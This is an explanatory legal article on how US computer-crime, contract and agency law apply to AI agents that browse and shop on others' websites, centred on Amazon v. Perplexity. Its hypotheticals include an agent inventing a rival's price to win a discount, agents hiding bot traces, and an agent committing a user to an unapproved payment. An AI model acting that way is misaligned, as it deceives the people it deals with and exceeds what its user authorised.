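# Legal duties of AI agents toward the websites and systems they use

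## Who owes duties when an AI agent acts on a website?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as browsing or buying. An agent can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot can only suggest one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, ordered groceries and reserved restaurant tables by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser much as a person would. The websites that agents use nearly always belong to someone else, who may not want agents there. Most of the law relevant to these visits is older than AI agents and consists of rules for people and companies.

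One small purchase can raise most of the problems. A user asks an agent to buy a pair of headphones from an online shop for no more than $150. The shop's terms of use, a contract offered to everyone who uses the site, forbid AI agents. The agent finds the headphones at $170, asks a human clerk for a discount through the shop's chat window, and places the order. Nobody at the shop knows that the clerk was chatting with software.

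An agent's actions on a website involve three parties. The user is the person or firm whose instructions the agent carries out. The developer, called the "provider" in the EU's AI Act, is the company that builds and supplies the agent. The site operator, here the shop, owns the website. The user normally has a contract with the developer and often has one with the shop too. The developer and the shop may have no contract with each other, which is one reason site operators who want to stop an agent by acting against its developer look to areas of law other than contract.

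### What happens when an agent visits a site

When someone opens a web page, their browser requests it from the server, the computer that hosts the site, and displays what the server sends back. Each request normally includes a user-agent string, a short text in which the software names itself. "User agent" here means any browser or other program that fetches pages, not specifically an AI agent. Site operators use the string to sort visitors, and many ban bots by name, such as "GPTBot" (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*).

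Whoever sends a request also writes its user-agent string and can put anything in it, so website operators look for other traces too. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) lists the reputation of the network address, signs of a browser that runs without a screen, and request rates that no human could manage. These checks worked well against older bots, but an agent that drives an ordinary browser leaves fewer such traces. Some agents also avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away.

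When a user logs in with a password, the server generates a cookie, a string of characters unique to that user. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back on later visits, so the shop recognises the customer without a new login. To the server, any software driving that browser looks like the customer. South and colleagues distinguish authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do. The cookie handles authentication, but it doesn't settle whether the shop's permission to its customer extends to the customer's software, which is the issue in much of the litigation about agents.

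A click on "buy" sends the server a request with the same cookie and delivery address, whether a person or a program makes it.

Where an agent's requests come from makes a legal difference. A local agent sends them from the user's own device, while a remote agent sends them from the developer's servers. The best-documented local example is Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), a court brief from a digital-rights group, describes its three components as a conventional browser on the user's computer, an assistant that works only inside that browser, and a set of AI models on Perplexity's servers. If the user wants headphones, the browser fetches the shop's page, and the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers return an instruction on how to navigate the page,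 and the assistant carries it out in the browser. Only the browser ever contacts the shop. An agent can therefore be local even if, like Comet, it does its AI processing largely on the developer's servers.

With a remote agent, the developer runs the browser too. The shop receives requests from a data centre, unlike those of ordinary customers, and the user's login has to reach a machine the user does not own. Where the browser runs mattered a great deal to the federal appeals court that ruled for Perplexity against Amazon in August 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns developers in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that an agent that contacts a site's servers directly may fare worse.

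### Why the agent itself owes nothing

An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, though it is harmless shorthand to say that one "obeyed" or "broke" a site's rules. The law places duties only on persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies. An agent cannot pay a fine or damages or appear in court, as *Agentic AI Part II* (Frankfurt Kurnit) notes. The judges in Amazon's case called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Any "duty of the agent" is therefore a duty of its user or developer, and if neither has one, the site operator has no one to sue.

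The word "agent" makes this harder to see because it already has a legal meaning. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Estate agents and employees who sign for deliveries are examples. Both sides must consent to the relationship, and Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law from 2006, likewise treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" rather than agents. Kolt quotes that line in the 2025 version of *Governing AI Agents* and calls this view the apparent consensus, though a few scholars have argued since the 1990s that the law should treat a computer that does a human agent's job as it would a human agent.

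Desai and Riedl give a further, more practical reason for caution. Agency law deters misconduct by human agents through the threat of personal loss. A buyer who hides that they are acting for a client becomes personally liable on the contract, and a disloyal agent can lose pay. Software has no pay to lose and no interest in avoiding lawsuits, so a duty placed on the program would change nothing unless a person were also responsible for it.

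Companies have tried to avoid liability by treating their software as a separate party. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a customer a discount that the airline did not want to give. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", but the tribunal rejected this in 2024. The chatbot belonged to the site operator rather than a visitor, but the reasoning also applies to visitors' agents. Someone had to be responsible for the promise, and the company that ran the chatbot was the obvious candidate. The EU's AI Act similarly makes particular actors in the supply chain accountable however autonomous the system is, as the trade publication PYMNTS notes.

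### How an agent's act becomes a person's act

The simplest approach treats the agent as a tool and its acts as those of the person using it. If a user tells an agent to buy headphones and it buys them, the user has bought headphones. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott compared such programs in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt thinks these comparisons no longer fit, since agents now exercise discretion and can deceive. The approach is harder to apply when the agent does something nobody asked for. Suppose it makes up a claim that a rival sells the same headphones for $130 and tells this to the clerk. The user wanted a discount but didn't ask the agent to lie, and the developer had never heard of the shop. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) adds that it may be impossible to prove whether a given output came from the user's instruction, the software's own decision or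 a mixture of the two. The user and the developer can also both be using the tool at once, because the user sets the goal while the developer's servers supply the individual steps.

An employer's liability for staff would fit the invented price better, if it applied. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Articles by Anat Lior (2020) and Mihailis Diamantis (2023) extend the idea to AI. Its appeal is that whoever gives work to a machine and takes the benefit should also bear the damage. Daniel Gervais and John Nay respond to the usual objection that software has no mind and so cannot intend anything. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their argument, courts have always inferred intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds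 either.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argues against the employment analogy because an AI system is not a person and so cannot be an employee. It also argues that an employer may have too little control over autonomous and unforeseeable acts to be liable for them. The first point is formal, and a court or legislature could get around it. The second seems stronger, at least for a consumer who was buying headphones and could neither train the agent nor watch its every message. It is weaker for a company that runs hundreds of agents as a business. For now the analogy is only a proposal by scholars, so a shop would be unwise to build its case on it.

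Liability for negligence depends on whether the user or the developer failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The agent's own status doesn't matter, since the fault lies in how a person built it, set it up or supervised it. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that a user asks to arrange speaking access and meetings, and that commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship payment in the process. It proposes asking first whether the software gave the user a real chance to check the commitment before the agent made it. If there was no spending cap and no request for confirmation, the developer may have to pay. If the user had knowingly given the agent blanket authority over payments, a court may divide the loss according to each side's share of the fault, which American lawyers call comparative negligence.

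Developers will probably say that the user should have stepped in. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when the developer's own design prevents the user from seeing what the agent's sub-agents are doing, the user's failure to intervene is a foreseeable result of that design and does not excuse the developer. This is also an academic proposal, though it stays close to ordinary principles of causation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. It compensates only individuals, however, so a shop that is a company cannot claim under it.

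### The rules and their enforcers

Six kinds of rule bear on the headphone purchase, and different people can enforce them.

| Kind of rule | What it asks about the headphones | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law, chiefly the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) | Did someone enter the shop's computers without permission? | Prosecutors; in the US also a victim with large enough losses, by civil suit |
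| Contract | Did someone break terms to which they had agreed? | The other party to the contract, by civil suit |
| Tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract | Did the visit harm the shop, for instance by burdening its servers? | Whoever suffered the harm, by civil suit |
| Anti-circumvention law, which protects technical locks on copyrighted works | Did someone get round such a lock? | Copyright owners and others whom the breach injured; prosecutors in wilful commercial cases |
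| Disclosure law | Did someone have to tell the clerk that the customer in the chat was an AI? | Mostly public authorities, such as state attorneys general in the US and national regulators in the EU |
| Fraud | Did a deliberate or reckless lie win the discount? | The deceived party, by civil suit; prosecutors in criminal cases |

A shop can bring a civil claim under the CFAA only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*), and a discount on one pair of headphones falls well short of that. A contract claim has no minimum loss, but the shop must show that the person it sues had accepted the terms. To bring either claim, the shop must first notice that an agent was there, which is hard when a local agent uses the customer's own IP address, browser and cookie. A distinctive user-agent string would make the agent easy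 to detect, but according to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant.

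## What does US computer-crime law forbid automated visitors to do?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, has no special rule for bots. Codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1030, it covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby gets information from a protected computer, whether by hand or through automated requests. Congress did not define "without authorization," and most of the cases that now matter for AI agents are about what it means.

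### What a site operator must prove

In a civil suit under this provision, a site operator has to show that:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, which the Supreme Court takes to mean entering the system or a part of it;
- the defendant had no authorization to do so, or had some and exceeded it by getting at information they were "not entitled so to obtain";
- the defendant obtained information as a result;
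- the information came from a protected computer, meaning one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which today takes in practically any computer on the internet;
- the conduct caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

"Loss" includes the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, plus revenue lost because service was down. A few other harms, such as physical injury or a threat to public health, also allow a civil suit, but they rarely involve shopping websites. An operator that wins its suit can recover economic damages and obtain an injunction. Congress ruled out civil CFAA suits over the negligent design of software, so a shop can't use this statute against a developer merely for designing an agent carelessly.

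Prosecutors do not need to prove the $5,000 loss. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, which would cover most companies that run agents as a business. Courts read the statute the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling in a lawsuit between two technology companies over scraping, the automated collection of content from websites, also helps define what counts as a crime.

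### Facebook v. Power Ventures: taking permission back

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Users gave it their Facebook usernames and passwords. In December 2008 Power offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on that person's Facebook profile, and more than 60,000 promotional emails went out through Facebook's system. Much like a remote agent today, Power acted inside customers' accounts with their consent.

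Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on December 1 and blocked its IP address. Power switched addresses and kept accessing Facebook. Its chief executive, Steven Vachani, wrote that a block could become "a national battle that gets us huge attention".

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on the case in *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Power Ventures*. It held that Power had no authorization to access Facebook's computers after receiving Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Before then, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough, since giving it was like letting a friend log in to an email account. The court compared Power to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box and turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban him even though he has the key. Power likewise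 needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The bank has an obvious reason for its ban, but the holding does not require a site operator to have a good reason.

The same judges limited the rule, holding that neither breaking a site's terms of use nor getting around an IP block violates the CFAA "without more". A blocked visitor may never learn of the block, or may blame a roommate who shares the address. Power lost because Facebook had told it directly to stay out and Power admitted ignoring the message. Facebook met the $5,000 requirement with the hours its staff had spent investigating and responding. The Ninth Circuit also held Vachani personally liable because he had thought up and directed the promotion.

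### Van Buren v. United States: gates and purposes

The Supreme Court first examined the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in depth in 2021, in a case that did not involve a website. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, searched a law-enforcement database for licence-plate information in exchange for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the meaning of "so" in the phrase "entitled so to obtain". The government argued that a person is "entitled so" to obtain information only in the circumstances in which they have permission to do so. Van Buren argued that "so" meant only "by using a computer", and that his motive did not matter because he was allowed to look up plates by computer.

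Six justices agreed with Van Buren. In their example, an employee who is allowed to open Folder Y does not break the law by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but does break it by opening Folder X, which is closed to that employee. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. Justice Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, relied on property law, under which someone with permission to enter a field for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another. He saw no reason to treat computers differently.

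The decision ended a long disagreement among the appeals courts. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had allowed liability when someone used permitted access for an improper purpose, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth had not. Under the decision, breaking a website rule that limits a visitor's purpose, such as "for personal shopping only", is not a federal crime.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn: pages with no gate

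hiQ, a small data company, used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff were likely to leave. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter that cited the CFAA, and said it had put technical blocks in place. hiQ sued, and a district court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the case is decided, forbidding LinkedIn to shut it out. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration after *Van Buren*. In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022) the judges upheld the injunction a second time.

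The facts closely resembled those of *Power Ventures*, in which a company also kept accessing a site after receiving a letter and being blocked, but the data in that case was behind a password. The court sorted computers into those open to everyone, those that require authorization and have granted it, and those that require authorization and have not granted it. Only the last kind can give rise to liability. Public profiles belong to the first kind, so in the terms of *Van Buren* there is no gate to raise or lower, and refusing one visitor is a ban rather than a lack of authorization. The judges also relied on the statute's history. Congress compared the offence to breaking and entering, and the original 1984 version covered only government and financial computers and those holding national-security information, none of which were open to the public.

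LinkedIn had a decent textual argument against this. A neighbouring provision covers only "nonpublic" government computers, but the provision on protected computers generally omits that word, which suggests that it covers public websites too. The Ninth Circuit answered that Congress added "nonpublic" to make clear that someone who may visit an agency's public website can still break the law by entering its other machines. The ruling did not finally settle the question, because at that stage hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" about the CFAA. It also gave hiQ no immunity from other claims, and hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on contract.

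### Where the lines fall

Anyone can open the headphone shop's product pages, so in the Ninth Circuit an agent probably does not violate the CFAA by reading the $170 price there, even if the terms of use forbid it and the shop has written to the agent's developer to object.

By contrast, entering a customer's account with a stolen or guessed password is the intrusion that Congress had in mind. If the customer has shared the login, the software at least arguably has permission until the shop withdraws it. A general clause in the terms of use is not enough to withdraw permission, but a letter sent directly to the developer is. A developer that keeps entering the account after that is in the same position as Power Ventures, although the customer, who received no letter, may go on shopping by hand. All this assumes that the developer is the one entering the account. Ropes & Gray note that the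 *Power Ventures* court took this for granted, and Perplexity later beat Amazon on this point.

### Can words alone close a gate?

In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the justices declined to decide whether limits on access must be technological or can also come from a contract or policy. The Congressional Research Service suggests three readings. First, a written rule might be enough to put a whole area off limits, so an employee who plays solitaire could break the law if company policy barred access to the "games" folder, even if the folder had no password. Second, the test might be mostly technological, with written rules helping to show what a technical barrier means, as when a company sets a password and then shares it freely. Third, the justices may have been leaving room for decisions like *Power Ventures*, in which a letter ends permission. The first reading fits badly with the majority's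 concern that the government's view would turn millions of "otherwise law-abiding citizens" into criminals.

A shop could try to exploit the gap by writing into its terms that a customer's permission to use the site ends the moment an AI agent logs in. Breaching a term of use is not enough for liability, but using a site after permission has been revoked is, and this clause is both a term and a revocation. The Ninth Circuit noted the problem of automatic, boilerplate revocation in 2016 but did not resolve it. I expect most courts would treat such a clause as an ordinary term, because the reasons for excusing people who break terms they have never read apply equally to it. No ruling discussed here settles the point.

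Also, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, questions whether *Power Ventures* is still good law in the Ninth Circuit, but that court treated it as binding in *hiQ* and distinguished it again in Amazon's case.

### Ryanair v. Booking.com

Other circuits do not have to follow *hiQ*. The best-developed test elsewhere is a case in Delaware, in the Third Circuit. Ryanair sued the travel agency Booking.com there in September 2020 over automated collection of data from Ryanair's website, after sending letters telling Booking.com to stop. In October 2022 the court refused to dismiss the CFAA claims.

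Judge William Bryson then narrowed the case before trial. He accepted that unauthorized access to pages behind a login could violate the CFAA, which is consistent with *Power Ventures*. But he rejected the claim under the provision on obtaining information, because Booking.com had received only what its own customers had typed in. The same reasoning might help an agent that only fills in an order form, but it would not help one that reads a customer's order history.

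Other CFAA claims went to a jury in the summer of 2024. The jury found Booking.com liable for entering the password-protected part of Ryanair's site through a third party. Holland & Knight (2024), the law firm that represented Ryanair, believes this was the first civil CFAA claim to reach a jury verdict. The jury put Ryanair's loss at exactly $5,000, the statutory minimum. McCarthy, in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, blames a confusing jury instruction for that improbable figure.

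In January 2025 Judge Bryson set the verdict aside, finding that Ryanair had not proved "at least $5,000 of loss attributable to Booking.com" (Irish Legal News, *Judge overturns Ryanair's US court win against Booking.com*, 2025). By July 2025 the case was before the Third Circuit, where a brief warned of harm to data journalists (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com*, 2025).

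Ryanair had a password gate, warning letters and a favourable jury, but still lost because it could not prove the financial loss the CFAA requires. This makes it harder for site operators to use the CFAA against agents. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described the relevant losses as technological harms, such as corrupted files. An agent that looks at a few pages and buys headphones causes no such harm. Staff time spent on the investigation was enough in *Power Ventures*, and the statute does count the cost of responding to an offence. But an operator now has to show clearly that the particular defendant caused that cost.

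### California's version

California's computer-crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), is section 502 of its Penal Code. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" data from it. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Power Ventures* that the access must be knowing but need not be unauthorized. The CDAFA's wording could therefore cover someone who logs in with permission but copies data without it, whom the CFAA often does not cover after *Van Buren*. So far the difference in wording has had limited effect. Power lost under both statutes from the date of Facebook's letter, and the appeals court also reached the same result under both in Amazon's case.

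### Does the statute make criminals of ordinary people?

Even before AI agents existed, critics complained that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) reaches too far, usually citing shared passwords and terms of use that few people read. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute in support of Perplexity, applies this complaint to automated tools. It argues that a service that opens a user's account at the user's request acts with the user's authority and needs no separate permission from the platform. On this view, if a letter from the platform could change that, a private company would be deciding what is a crime, and could use that power against a critical journalist as well as a spammer. The brief cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social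 network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them. This is decent evidence that lawsuits frighten researchers, but they feared being sued over findings or data, and the CFAA is only one possible basis for such a suit.

Site operators reply that they own the servers. LinkedIn told the Ninth Circuit that it blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, and that if it could not exclude scrapers, companies would have to choose between leaving public pages open to attack and hiding them behind passwords. It also argued that people who make a profile public do not agree to its collection for every purpose. The judges saw a greater danger in letting platforms monopolise public information. They added that the injunction still allowed LinkedIn to use technical defences against attacks, and that it might still have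 other claims, such as breach of contract.

Website operators have a stronger case on logged-in pages. A company that has received a letter addressed to it, as Power had, cannot claim that it broke the law unknowingly, which removes much of the worry about people committing crimes by accident. The ACLU's other objection still applies, because the letter lets the platform choose whom to expose to prosecution and for what reason. According to the ACLU brief, Amazon concedes that the CFAA does not apply to public websites, so the main remaining dispute is over logged-in customer accounts.

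## Who accesses a website when an agent does the clicking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to someone who "accesses" a computer, and until recently it was usually obvious who that was. In *Power Ventures*, the judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* was the first case in which a federal appeals court had to decide who accesses a customer's account when an AI agent clicks on the customer's instructions. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit concluded that the customer does. On this view, Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon's repeated demands that it stay out made no difference under the CFAA.

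### How Comet shops on Amazon

Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant, the optional AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, to find headphones for under $150. According to Ropes & Gray and McSherry and colleagues, the Assistant then works in a loop until the task is finished. The customer's computer sends Perplexity's servers a screenshot of the page, sometimes with relevant browsing history, and the servers send back an instruction for the next step. The browser then sends Amazon another request, with the cookie that identifies the customer.

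Perplexity's servers exchange data only with the customer's computer, and the customer's password stays on that computer. Perplexity can still receive private information from an Amazon account without logging in to it, because the Assistant may send Perplexity details of whatever page is open. Those details can include the customer's order history, if the customer has opened that page or told the Assistant to.

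### Amazon's warnings and Perplexity's refusal

According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents, and that Perplexity later broke the agreement. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this after the Comet Assistant began shopping there. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter in October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon demanded in the letter that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and openly identify its agents.

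Amazon wanted the Assistant to send its own user-agent string. Perplexity declined, presumably because Amazon had said it would use the string to block the Assistant. Amazon complained that without the string, Comet's activity looked the same as a human customer's. In response, Perplexity argued in a blog post, "Bullying is not innovation", that an agent inherits the permissions of the user it works for.

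The companies also disagree about Amazon's motives. Yona (2026) reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Amazon cites the security of customer accounts and a "degraded shopping experience", while Perplexity suspects that Amazon mainly fears shoppers will see fewer advertisements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that the company expects to work with outside agents eventually, on its own terms. This position fits either motive equally well. The motive matters little in law, because *Power Ventures* lets a site operator withdraw permission without giving a good reason.

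Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the CDAFA. It asked at once for a preliminary injunction.

### Judge Chesney's injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). She relied on *Power Ventures*, where Facebook users' consent was no longer enough after Facebook sent its letter. Amazon had also sent Perplexity letters. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied that reasoning to AI agents before.

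Her order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into "Amazon's protected computer systems" or using anyone's account to let them in. It also required Perplexity to delete the customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)).

In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy (2026) called the short order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents after *Van Buren*. The tone is harsh, but the reasoning did have a gap. The outcome depended on whether Perplexity was the one entering the accounts, because *Power Ventures* more or less dictated the result if it was. The judge said little about that question.

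Perplexity appealed the next day. The injunction was due to take effect on March 17, but before then the Ninth Circuit put it on hold for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. Comet could therefore keep shopping at Amazon.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. On that view, Perplexity would have been in the same position as Power Ventures. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that nobody had written the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (reported by Stockopedia). Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, rejected the key analogy and avoided the question of intent.

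The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot itself access anything under the statute. This alone did not clear Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that the judges cited includes companies, and a company can break into a computer with a tool just as a person can.

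The judges decided who had entered Amazon's computers by looking at the meaning of "access", which *Van Buren* had defined as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, and in their view neither by itself amounted to entering Amazon's servers. The user's browser made every request to Amazon, so the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

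Amazon had objected that the Assistant is not a passive browser feature, since Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at checkout. The judges did not choose between these descriptions, as Rijo notes. Amazon's argument is stronger, because autofill enters details the user has already stored, while a model on Perplexity's servers chooses the Assistant's next click. But the court could accept this and still hold that choosing a user's next step is different from accessing the site.

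#### Two earlier cases about Facebook

The judges explained that *Power Ventures* did not bind them because it dealt mostly with authorization and hardly at all with access. The facts also differed because, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

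*Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), from a federal district court in California, was more helpful to Perplexity. The 2021 version of BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice, collected only data that Meta had already sent to the user, and the court found that it was not actively accessing or communicating with Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, because it makes the browser request new pages. But with both products, the developer's servers had no direct contact with the platform's. Ropes & Gray regards this as the fact that decided the case.

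#### Lenity and the California statute

The CFAA is a criminal law even when a company sues under it, so the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. They thought Amazon's reading required a "novel interpretation far afield" from the law's purpose of stopping hackers. That reading might also have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted that.

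Amazon's claim under the CDAFA failed for the same reason, though the reasoning is thinner here. California defines access more broadly. Under the definition quoted by McSherry and colleagues, accessing a computer includes to "instruct" it, "communicate with" it or "cause input to" it, and the statute also covers a person who causes someone else's access. The judges accepted that the definition was broader but held that the inquiry still focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access", which they again took to be the user. A company whose servers choose each click could naturally count as causing the input, even though the user's computer delivers it. The California claim therefore looks like Amazon's better chance to reopen the question of access.

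#### Harm

To get a preliminary injunction, a party must show that it has a good chance of winning, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product and that customers would have a worse experience. The judges found this abstract, because shoppers who choose to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant for its mistakes (SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026)). They also found little evidence of a cybersecurity risk. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

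### What the decision leaves open

The judges limited their holding to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the evidence before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, in a passage McCarthy quotes. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and they added in footnote 5 that Amazon can still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users".

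The judges also declined to say what would happen if a developer had more control over its agent, or if the agent were more autonomous. They left the rest of Amazon's CFAA claim undecided, including, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes, whether Perplexity lacked authorization and whether Amazon proved the $5,000 loss the statute requires. Because Amazon asked for the injunction at the start of the lawsuit, the appeal considered only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence available then. Evidence that Perplexity's servers do more than the two sides described could change the answer.

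On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Amazon argued in its petition that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful and potentially destructive AI agents (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026)), and called Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court denied the request on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case has gone back to the district court, and news outlets had reported no further ruling there by early December 2026.

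### Why the choice of argument matters

Perplexity's supporters gave the judges two reasons to rule in its favor. McSherry and colleagues, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the browser maker Mozilla and others, argued that Perplexity never accessed Amazon. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute put more weight on the user's permission. In their view, a customer who may look at her own order history may also share it with Perplexity, even if Amazon objects.

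The court adopted EFF's argument about access, which produced a narrower decision than one based on the user's permission. A decision based on permission would protect every agent that works at a user's request, wherever the agent runs. But *Power Ventures* had already held that a platform can override the user's permission by writing to the service, and a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier decision of its own court. The access argument avoids that conflict but protects only developers whose computers do not contact the site.

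The Ninth Circuit's decision covers many of the tools that the ACLU raised concerns about in its brief. The Citizen Browser Project, for example, gave volunteers a browser that let researchers see what appeared in their Facebook and YouTube feeds. New York University's Ad Observatory offered an extension with which Facebook users could share the political advertisements they saw, until Meta threatened the project with legal action. Jake Karr of the Knight Institute called the decision "a win for user control" and for independent journalism and research (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). These tools run on the volunteers' own computers, and the decision does not offer the same help to a researcher who logs in to volunteers' accounts from a university server.

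Trade associations of retailers, news publishers and airlines filed briefs too, so businesses well beyond Amazon evidently expect the question to reach them.

### What if the developer's computers do the browsing?

Now suppose the headphone customer uses a remote agent. She gives it her shop login, and it opens a browser in the developer's data centre, signs in and places the order. The shop has already told the developer in writing to keep out of customer accounts.

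The shop has a much better case here than Amazon had. The developer's computers contact the shop's server, so the main fact that protected Perplexity is missing. If a court decides that the developer is accessing the account, the next issue is whether that access is authorized. *Power Ventures* favours the shop on this issue, because the developer received a letter addressed to it and carried on. Cooley also warns that agents carry more risk when they do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

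| Service | Whose computer contacts the site | What the developer contributes | Who accesses the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures (2016) | Power's | Uses customers' logins and sends messages through Facebook | Power, as the court assumed |
| BrandTotal's 2021 extension (2022) | The user's | Collects data that Meta has already sent to the user | The user |
| Comet (2026) | The user's | Analyses screenshots and chooses the next step | The user, on a preliminary view |
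| A remote shopping agent | The developer's | Runs the browser, holds the login and chooses the next step | Untested, probably the developer |

The developer could still argue that direct contact cannot be the whole test, because a virtual private network (VPN), which relays its customers' web traffic through its own servers, contacts every site they visit. Few people would say that the VPN company shops at Amazon when its customers do. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's post, mentions a copyright case about Cablevision, which offered customers a remote video recorder. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. By the same logic, a customer who orders headphones through a rented browser might be the one accessing the shop.

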